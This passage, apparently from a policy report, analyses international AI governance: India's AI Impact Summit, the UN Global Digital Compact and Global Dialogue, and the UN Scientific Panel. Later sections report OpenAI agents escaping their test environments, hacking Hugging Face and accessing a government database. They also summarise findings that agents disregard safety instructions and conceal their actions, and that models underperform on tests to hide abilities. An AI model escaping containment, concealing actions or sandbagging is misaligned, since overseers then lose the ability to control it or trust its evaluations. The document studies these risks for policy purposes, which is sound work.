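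The weak wording probably helped India get so many signatures. At the summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Yet the United States endorsed the declaration, after refusing to join the statement from the previous summit in Paris. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers that the Trump administration may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new governance bodies. The United States might not have endorsed a declaration that set up even a small organisation modelled on the ISA.

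The New Delhi Declaration makes nobody responsible for the products. An ISA programme can also fail, but the ISA has a treaty, a staff and a yearly meeting of ministers who can ask what happened. The declaration has no secretariat, budget or reporting duty for governments, and sets no deadline for any product to be working. Three days after the summit, Nachiappan warned in *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* that without a concrete implementation plan, people might remember the summit more for signalling than for delivery.

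CircleID's *AI the Squandered Opportunity in India* goes further, accusing the declaration's drafters of taking central responsibility away from the UN in favour of a model in which states and companies share control. The declaration does leave out the UN, but a voluntary text cannot remove the UN's role, and India has since backed the UN as the place to negotiate. 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* argues that India's "public" digital infrastructure relies too heavily on private companies. This matters for the commons because a country that adopts a shared system may come to depend on the companies that maintain it.

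### What the companies promised

Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the Indian company Sarvam AI, signed the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, which should help governments study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that current evaluations cover poorly.

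Testing in more languages could improve safety as well as access. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison in English but answers the same question in Swahili, a developer that tests only in English will miss the fault. However, the commitments do not require a company to fix what it finds, delay a release or let an outsider check the results. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) explains that companies are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework. That framework, which the G7 developed, is also voluntary.

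The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Brakel complained that people had urgently raised risks ranging from child safety to loss of control in the corridors, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome".

### What has happened since

The follow-up has been modest, and much of it has gone through existing institutions. In May 2026 Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the working group on AI resources, presented a platform called MAITRI as one of the group's two main results and said that the real work was only beginning. The platform is meant to connect governments and researchers with computing power, data and models, so that each country does not have to start from scratch.

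In October India took part in the AI for Good Lab of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, as one of ten pilot countries. According to Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026), India brings its model of shared computing and open datasets to the lab, and a workshop in New Delhi discussed a "sandbox" where countries could test AI tools for fairness and safety before using them widely. The ITU already has members, staff and a budget, so India can spread its approach through the lab without founding a new body.

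On 17 February 2026, during the summit, the Solar Alliance itself launched a "Global Mission on AI for Energy" for its more than 120 member countries, according to *ISA Launches Global AI Mission to Fast-Track Clean Energy in 120+ Nations*. The mission aims to align policy, data systems and finance so that utilities can use AI to run more resilient grids and add small-scale solar power. Down To Earth's *International Solar Alliance launches global AI-for-Energy mission to accelerate clean power* notes that the mission presents India's digital infrastructure as a template.

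A utility might, for instance, use AI to predict when clouds will cut the output of thousands of rooftop panels, and bring in other power in time. This use of AI supports the ISA's existing work but gives it no role in governing AI. The mission does show that a standing body has the advantage of being able to take on a new subject without a new treaty, though each addition stretches the ISA's small staff further.

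India has been more cautious about joining organisations led by other countries. It stayed out of the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, suggests security concerns as a possible reason.

### India's case for voluntary cooperation

Indian officials argue that most countries cannot take part in AI governance on equal terms until they have more capacity. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026 that developing countries must first close "glaring capacity gaps", according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). This is a reasonable point about safety as well as development, because a government without engineers or computing power cannot test a model or judge whether a proposed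 standard suits its hospitals and banks.

India's proposals also reflect distrust of the likely rule-makers. Nachiappan reads the summit's emphasis on "democratisation" as a hedge against rules dominated by advanced economies and a signal that governance should not mean restriction. The fear is that safety rules will become grounds for denying countries technology. For example, a rule that only countries with approved security may buy the most advanced chips might stop thieves from stealing dangerous models, but it would also shut out countries that cannot afford the security and help the exporting countries keep their lead.

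India has reason to worry about restrictions on its access to technology. After India's nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries formed a group to control nuclear exports. In January 2025, the United States issued rules that would have limited India's purchases of advanced AI chips. The Trump administration later rescinded them, as MP-IDSA notes, but a future US administration could impose similar limits.

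Voluntary cooperation may also be the only feasible kind. CFR's *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* argues that there is no realistic prospect of a global consensus on binding treaties or institutions to regulate AI. This applies more to an agreement among all the major powers than to treaties in general, since the Council of Europe has already produced a binding convention with a smaller group.

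In *How Global AI Governance Could Work*, former Indian minister Jayant Sinha (2025) proposes building consent and accountability into digital systems as a substitute for heavy regulation. In India's data-sharing system, people can grant or withdraw permission to use their data, and regulators can follow the data without setting up a new supervisor. Countries could share the technical design and still choose their own balance between privacy and innovation. The approach suits a government that wants to know what a local bank does with its customers' data, but it offers much less protection against a dangerous model that a company trains in a private data centre abroad.

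### Access does not restrain developers

The whole Delhi programme has the same gap. If every product in the declaration worked perfectly, clinics in Senegal would have better software, Nepal would have trained officials, and developers would test their models in dozens more languages. But a company elsewhere could still train a model that helps people build biological weapons without any endorser of the declaration breaking a promise.

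The summit's defenders can fairly reply that it was never meant to restrain AI developers. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that earlier AI summits were not designed to produce binding international standards either. Widening access to AI is a separate task from restraining developers, and a failure to restrain them is no reason to withhold a tuberculosis test. The objection is stronger against treating the Delhi products as a substitute for safety rules.

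Other governments have since pressed for such rules. Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026) reports that leaders at the UN in September 2026 called for common safety standards for frontier models and ways to verify compliance, with Finland and Norway leading one initiative. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, responded by warning that AI must not create new divides and that others must not sideline developing countries' concerns.

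These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Abhishek Singh says that India is not pursuing the largest models because smaller ones trained on Indian data can meet most of its needs. Duties that applied only to developers of the most dangerous systems would therefore affect India little at first. India would worry that governments might later extend those duties to ordinary models or use them to justify limits on chip sales. A guarantee of access in the same agreement as the safety duties would address that concern better than a separate voluntary charter.

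## The Global Digital Compact and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Digital Compact (GDC) covers both access to AI and its safety, but it does not legally oblige any state to provide either. Its main results so far are two UN processes, a Scientific Panel that assesses evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others. The Dialogue first met in July 2026 and has one more session scheduled before the UN reviews whether to continue it.

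### What the compact commits states to

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The pact is a General Assembly resolution, so states did not sign or ratify the compact. The Assembly first voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, to set aside a Russian amendment on interference in states' domestic affairs, then adopted the pact and its annexes without a vote.

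The last of the compact's five objectives is to improve the international governance of AI. The promises vary in firmness, depending on the verb used and on who has to act.

| Operative verb | Who has to act | What they should do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Establish" | Member states | Set up a scientific panel on AI within the UN | Specific commitment |
| "Initiate" | Member states | Start a global dialogue on AI governance within the UN | Specific commitment |
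| "Promote" | Member states | Transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems | General commitment, with no test of whether a state has kept it |
| "Request" | The Secretary-General | Develop options for voluntary funding of AI capacity building | Instruction to UN officials |
| "Call on" | Standards organisations | Work together on compatible AI standards | Invitation |
| "Call on" | Technology companies and developers | Counter harm from AI-generated content and publish what they do about it | Invitation |

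The first two promises were the easiest to keep, because the Assembly can set up UN bodies by its own decision. The third requires so little that a government could do almost nothing and still claim to promote oversight. Of the items in the table, only the invitations are addressed to the organisations that build AI or write its technical standards. The compact does not require anyone to test a model before release or to report an accident.

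### What the Advisory Body recommended

Many of these ideas came from the Advisory Body, which Guterres formed in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, contains seven recommendations. The report came out on 19 September (UN, 2024), three days before the summit adopted the compact, but governments already knew the group's thinking from an interim report and regular briefings.

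| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body wanted | What states did in the compact |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | An annual report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks | Committed themselves to setting one up |
| Policy dialogue | Meetings twice a year, where governments could also share serious AI incidents | Committed themselves to starting one |
| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems | Called on standards organisations to cooperate |
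| Capacity development network | Linked centres offering training, computing power and data | Promised support through existing bodies |
| Global fund for AI | Money and donated resources for countries that lack them | Asked for options for voluntary funding |
| Global AI data framework | Common principles for the data used to train AI | Asked a UN commission to form a working group on data governance in general |
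| AI office | A small team reporting to the Secretary-General | Asked for a proposal for an office on digital technology in general |

States fully took up the two recommendations that mainly required meetings and experts. They left the ones that needed substantial funding for others to develop further.

The Advisory Body's caution about an international AI agency also reflected uncertainty about the future. During its consultations it met people who expected boundless benefits from AI and others who feared extinction, and its members did not claim to know who was right. They concentrated on near-term risks and opportunities, and proposed a network with a small office at its centre. But they did not rule out adding "harder functions" later, as had happened with the regimes that limit the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons.

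It was reasonable not to design an inspectorate before anyone had agreed what it should inspect. But none of the seven recommendations includes a threshold for reconsidering an inspectorate, so governments can always conclude that it is too early. The nuclear precedent is not very reassuring either, since the IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima.

### How resolution 79/325 limits the Dialogue

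The compact left the details of the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue to later talks, which Spain and Costa Rica led, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution created the 40-member panel and defined the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share experience. The Dialogue's agenda can include safe and trustworthy AI, capacity gaps, social and ethical effects, compatibility between national rules, human rights, human oversight and open-source models.

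Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that negotiators added a clause in June 2025 explicitly excluding military AI from the Dialogue's mandate. The mandate therefore doesn't cover an army's targeting software, but it does cover a commercial chatbot that helps someone design a pathogen, although defence ministries would worry about that too. The boundary is hardest to apply when a company sells the same model to hospitals and armed forces.

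The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

The resolution provides no new money and requires the Secretary-General to support both processes "within existing resources". States, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, for example to pay for delegates' travel. In 2026 the staff came from the Secretary-General's office, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the ITU and UNESCO, according to the UN (2026). The Dialogue meets regularly, but it is not a standing body because it has no secretariat or budget of its own.

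This avoids the Solar Alliance's dependence on one rich member, but the Dialogue relies on staff lent by offices that also need them for other work. The Dialogue also has a weaker safeguard against donors' influence. The Alliance's Assembly must approve a company's gift if it might create a conflict of interest, whereas the Dialogue's donors only have to accept that their contributions become public.

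The Global Dialogue's only regular outcome is the co-chairs' summary. Governments do not negotiate it or vote on it, so it cannot commit them to anything. The advantage is that no single government can veto a sentence it dislikes.

### The first session in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group in the consultations to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

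Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations. Other counts range from 2,200 to over 4,200 people, perhaps because Geneva hosted three large events that week.

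The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report on the first day. The UN had grouped the topics in the resolution into four themes, each with its own plenary discussion:

- AI opportunities and their social, economic and ethical implications
- AI divides, including computing power, skills and open-source models
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of national approaches
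- human rights, transparency and human oversight.

Guterres proposed a pledge on protecting children from AI and called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which the Dialogue has no mandate to discuss. The United States took part below ministerial level, although some accounts describe it as absent. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

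Governments' written statements differed widely on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compares them. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and those of Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law.

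These omissions suggest that human rights are a much lower priority for some governments than for others. They do not prove opposition, since the speeches were short and all of these governments allowed the adoption of a resolution that lists human rights among the Dialogue's subjects. EJIL: Talk! identifies universal access to AI, with the ability to set conditions on it, as the theme most likely to produce commitments.

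### What the co-chairs found, and what remained open

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. They reported four areas of "emerging convergence", in wording that the UN has published:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
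2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them takes sustained investment.
3. Protection of human rights, and of children in particular, has to run through the whole life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Safety had its own plenary but is not one of the summary's four headline areas. The closest is the fourth, which concerns cooperation and compatible approaches rather than what counts as a safe system. None of the four identifies a risk that all governments consider unacceptable or a test that a model should pass. Their order resembles the governments' ranking more than anyone else's, with capacity building prominent in the first two.

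These are the co-chairs' observations, which no government had to endorse. The third area in particular looks more settled in the summary than in the statements. Child protection may explain some of this, because it is easier to support than a general right to privacy. Few governments want to argue against it, and they can support it without accepting limits on their own surveillance.

The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) by the Center on International Cooperation, a policy centre at New York University. The disagreement covers most of what anyone would need to settle before founding a new body.

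The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Their task is harder than that of the 2026 co-chairs, who could describe what they had heard, because Resolution 79/325 requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas".

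Such an understanding would still not be binding, and its value would depend on how specific it is. Almost any policy would be consistent with an agreement that AI incidents are a priority. If governments instead agreed that each country should name an office to receive warnings about dangerous AI systems, anyone could check a year later which countries had done so. A specific commitment like this would be harder to negotiate, but a later agreement could build on it.

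### Whether a forum without decisions can change anything

Aneja and Gupta (2026), two researchers at Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, give the fullest criticism in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They argue that researchers and affected communities had already documented many, if not all, of the harms under discussion, that too little is being done about them, and that the UN has no authority to turn the discussions into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that need more debate from harms that are already well documented. For those harms, it would set expectations of companies and governments, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable "red lines" prohibiting certain uses of AI by anyone.

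Defenders point to the Dialogue's membership. Guterres told the opening session that it "gives every country a seat at the table" (ITU, 2026). CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* explains that the countries behind the Dialogue value the UN's legitimacy as the only universal platform. Current efforts to negotiate a UN convention on international tax have a similar motive.

This reply is strongest for the 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven initiatives the Advisory Body sampled. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting where several experts saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape the direction of AI governance. However, about 30 UN members sent no delegation. Some may have lacked the staff or travel money, which outside donations could help provide.

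But the value of a seat also depends on what the forum can decide. The ISA's members vote on its budget and its Director General, but the Dialogue has nothing comparable to vote on. The Advisory Body compared the link between its proposed panel and dialogue to the one between the IPCC and the UN climate conference. However, the climate conference is the governing body of a treaty, where the parties negotiate decisions about finance and reporting, while delegates to the Dialogue only discuss the Panel's findings.

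The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the central tension in universal membership: including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all will accept. Agreement is harder on safety than on access. Most countries would benefit from cheaper computing power, so they have a reason to negotiate about it. Restraint matters mainly in the few countries where companies train the most capable models, and a large majority in Geneva cannot substitute for those governments' consent. In September White House adviser Kratsios repeated the American objection at the Security Council, warning that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

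The Dialogue is also not designed for emergencies. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) doubts that such institutions could warn of an AI catastrophe and broker the cooperation needed to prevent it. In July 2026, the month of the Geneva session, a group of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Security Council discussed the risks of frontier AI on 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027. The Advisory Body had wanted governments to share incidents voluntarily at the Dialogue, but the resolution does not mention this.

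The critics are right that the Dialogue does not restrain anybody, but they give too little weight to its indirect uses. Governments had to put their positions in writing, so anyone preparing a later agreement can now see where resistance is likely. A recurring meeting also gives small countries a chance to form coalitions before the large ones settle the terms elsewhere. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, and one session is not enough to show them. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022. The Dialogue deserves little credit for that rise, because AI and its failures were in the news every week.

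Chatham House recommends using the new mechanisms for what they offer, which for the Dialogue means comparing national rules and organising help for countries with little capacity. A government that wants inspections or a duty to report incidents will need another instrument, though it could use the Dialogue to find supporters for one.

### Civil society had access, but its influence is unclear

The consultation was fairly open for a UN process. Civil society groups provided the largest share of the written submissions, and more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. Aneja and Gupta credit the co-chairs with asking participants how to structure the Dialogue and what it could add to existing forums.

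It is less clear what happened to the advice. On 8 July, the day after the session, 180 people from civil society, universities, governments and companies met in Geneva to assess it. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), they concluded that international AI governance had created places for exchange but had not shown how participants' contributions affect the results. They also complained that the inclusion of affected communities was more symbolic than real. The co-chairs, who attended, acknowledged that they had not yet reached some voices. A recurring demand in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) is for more openness about how the agenda is shaped.

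Practical obstacles mattered too. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises a joint assessment in which five coalitions asked for help with visas for participants from developing countries, speaking slots for civil society in the plenary, and confirmation of speakers at least two weeks in advance. An activist in Nairobi who is confirmed as a speaker only a few days beforehand may not have time to get a visa for Geneva. The coalitions do not report how many people missed the session for such reasons.

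They also wanted the summary to include red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. None of these appears in the four areas of convergence. The co-chairs may have considered the request and found too little support among governments, some of which use the surveillance tools in question. But nobody published an account of how they handled the submissions, so outsiders cannot tell whether they rejected the request after considering it or never read it. A short published response to the main proposals would fix this without changing the mandate.

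Aneja and Gupta add that the Dialogue largely avoided discussing the use of AI in war and in domestic surveillance. The mandate explains the first gap but not the second. Police surveillance is a civilian use of AI, and the Dialogue's list of subjects includes human rights and human oversight, so the next co-chairs could put surveillance on the agenda.

### The 2027 review

The compact provides for a high-level review during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which the UN has scheduled for September 2027. Under Resolution 79/325, the Assembly "may" then decide whether to continue the terms of reference of both the Panel and the Dialogue. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but names host events only for 2026 and 2027. The Panel's members have three-year terms, so the Dialogue is at greater risk of lapsing if governments cannot agree on what to do next.

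Could the review widen the mandate? The wording refers only to continuation, but this is not much of a legal obstacle. The Assembly wrote the mandate and can replace it with another resolution. The possible changes differ a lot in difficulty:

| Change | What it would require |
|---|---|
| A regular session for sharing AI incidents | A new clause in the mandate, and governments willing to disclose them |
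| More frequent meetings | More staff time and travel money |
| A permanent secretariat | Money from the UN budget, at a time when the UN is short of it |
| A negotiated declaration after each session | Governments' agreement on a text every year |
| Inclusion of military AI | Reopening a limit that negotiators deliberately wrote into the resolution |
| Binding duties on states | A separate treaty, which each state would have to join |

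The first change looks the most worthwhile because it would restore part of the Advisory Body's original plan without creating a new institution, and governments could begin with incidents that are already public. An annual session would be too slow for warnings, but officials could use it to compare how they had responded to incidents.

The General Assembly could not make the last change by rewriting the mandate, but it can start negotiations on a treaty, as it has done for international tax. A majority could vote to do the same for AI over American objections, though the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, might not join the resulting treaty.

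The May 2027 consultations will probably limit what is possible in September, since the resolution makes their result an input to the review. Experts at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought American engagement would improve any forum's chances. They doubted the General Assembly could achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. If the consultations produce only another list of shared concerns, the review will most likely leave the Dialogue much as it is.

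## The UN Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report

Governments that cannot agree on rules for AI may still agree on the facts. Proposals for an international body therefore often make a shared assessment of the evidence its first task. Such an assessment costs little and takes no authority from anyone. Later rules also depend on it, because states cannot limit dangerous models until they agree on how to recognise them. When the UN's Scientific Panel released its first report in July 2026, Guterres said that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

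AI now has two international assessments of this kind, the Panel's and the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, so it is unclear how far the two assessments can serve as checks on each other.

### The 2023 proposal for a fact-finding panel

On 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, seven people from technology and foreign policy called for an International Panel on AI Safety. They included DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) describes a body that would regularly evaluate what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and when further milestones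 might arrive. The panel would also help develop ways to measure things where researchers had not agreed on any. It would deal only with safety and security, and would have no power to regulate or make policy.

A company that shares its test results with a regulator may give it grounds for a ban, so the company has a reason to disclose little. It might share more with a panel that has no regulatory powers. Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to protect trade secrets well enough for every major developer to share detailed information. If a developer found that an unreleased model could guide a novice through one step in making a pathogen, it could tell the panel in confidence, and the panel could warn governments that such models exist without publishing the method.

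But the proposal would not require the developer to tell anyone. Amodei and Suleyman also ran companies that the panel would have assessed, and a body without powers is easy for a company to support. The proposal left open how to secure long-term funding and keep the panel out of political fights, and the UN Panel has since had trouble with both.

### How the climate panel works

The model for the proposal was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no research of its own. Governments agree on the outline of a report, then scientists assess the published research and write the chapters. Governments and other experts comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet the authors and go through a short summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The authors can reject wording that the evidence does not support, and they remain responsible for the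 chapters.

This procedure commits governments to the text. In 2021 they approved a statement that humans have unequivocally warmed the climate, so a minister who disputes this in a later negotiation has to disown something their own government accepted.

The IPCC's procedure is slow, with each cycle taking six to seven years. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Line-by-line approval also lets any government try to soften a finding it dislikes. The delay alone would probably rule this procedure out for AI, since a seven-year assessment finished today would have begun in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

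The UN's Scientific Panel reports every year, and its text does not need government approval. It reports much faster than the IPCC, but governments can ignore its findings more easily.

### Choosing the 40 members

States first had to decide who would pick the experts. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a May 2025 draft that gave the job to a committee of 20, with states electing half and the Secretary-General appointing the rest. The final resolution dropped the committee. Guterres held an open call and recommended 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint.

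The UN General Assembly barred UN employees from the panel and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

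The Assembly had founded the Panel without a vote, but when it appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The American representatives called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. They refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection of the Panel's members was not transparent. The charge of overreach is hard to reconcile with the Panel's role, which is limited to summarising research. The complaint about selection is stronger, because three UN bodies with their own AI programmes screened the candidates and now provide staff for the Panel's secretariat.

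Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, citing the member's close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. China asked the Panel to make capacity building a core issue.

### Independence and money

Panel members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. They must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term. The UN does not review or approve the findings. The drafting staff answer to the Panel on the content of its reports and to the United Nations University on administrative matters.

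These rules barely cover how the Panel should work. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the procedures for conflicts of interest and for preparing reports. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on equivalent rules for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution. After the appointment vote, Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

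Four of the Panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. Excluding such people would deprive the Panel of some of its best knowledge of advanced systems. Publishing a register of interests and barring members from working on passages about their employers would reduce the risk of bias while keeping that knowledge.

Like the Dialogue, the Panel relies partly on voluntary contributions. In its first report, the Panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund and says it could not have done its work without them, but it does not state how much each gave. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

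A donor's investments do not prove that anyone changed a finding, and the Panel's brief on OpenAI's agents, published four days before Ahmed's article, is critical of the company. Still, the Panel has no powers and relies on its reputation for independence. Regular funding from the UN budget would protect that reputation better than disclosure does, although American opposition would make that funding hard to get.

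### What the first report found

The Panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Many older tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may perform worse to hide a dangerous ability.

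The report's figures show that few organisations control the technology. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025, so firms make most decisions about safeguards and release.

It also finds that the benefits of AI depend heavily on how people use the technology. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease. The screening prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat those who tested positive. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, but the students who had relied on it underperformed in a later assessment. A version that gave guided hints reduced this problem.

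The Panel could not reach a firm conclusion on several questions. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the size of the risk remains poorly understood. There is also little evidence on whether the more than 40 types of AI governance instrument work.

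The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act. This limits the case for starting with an assessment. Shared evidence helps governments design rules, but requiring scientific agreement before every rule would favour whoever benefits from delay.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the report for defining AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. Earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU linked those people more closely to the systems they build, and governments may copy the UN's wording into their own policies. The criticism of the definition is fair, but Salvaggio acknowledges that the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

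The Panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and the report mostly keeps to this. It comes closest to advocacy when it calls a UN platform a "promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Governments that already distrust the UN will notice that the UN is also the Panel's host.

### Briefs on agents and capacity building

The Panel can also publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. It released its first on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that all three had occurred together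 in a real system.

The brief gives two explanations, which call for different remedies. One is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, which better network restrictions could fix. The other, which the Panel treats as more serious, is that current training methods can give agents unintended goals, leading them to disregard safety instructions they understand and cover up what they have done. If so, stronger barriers may fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

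The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* does not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is, but it also does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. It adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed two days after the brief appeared that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

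The brief came out in time for the General Assembly's high-level week and a Security Council meeting on frontier AI. The IPCC's procedure could not have produced it so quickly, and would have given the United States a chance to delay it. But Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel published this one as an "advance unedited version". Less scrutiny in exchange for speed seems acceptable for a warning about a recent event, as long as the Panel corrects mistakes openly. It has promised to keep earlier versions online.

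The UN Innovation Network listed a second brief, its *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, on 20 November. The brief says that countries do not need to develop frontier models to benefit from AI, and that tools for specific tasks in health and farming have already delivered documented gains. It also identifies a safety problem in unequal access, because users can get around some models' safeguards more easily in languages with little training data. A government could check this itself using tests written with native speakers.

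### How the Safety Report differs

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Britain provides its secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Bengio leads more than 100 contributors from universities, think tanks and AI safety organisations. More than 30 countries, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate experts to an advisory panel. Australia's nominee in 2026 was Liming Zhu of its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide the content.

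| | IPCC | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
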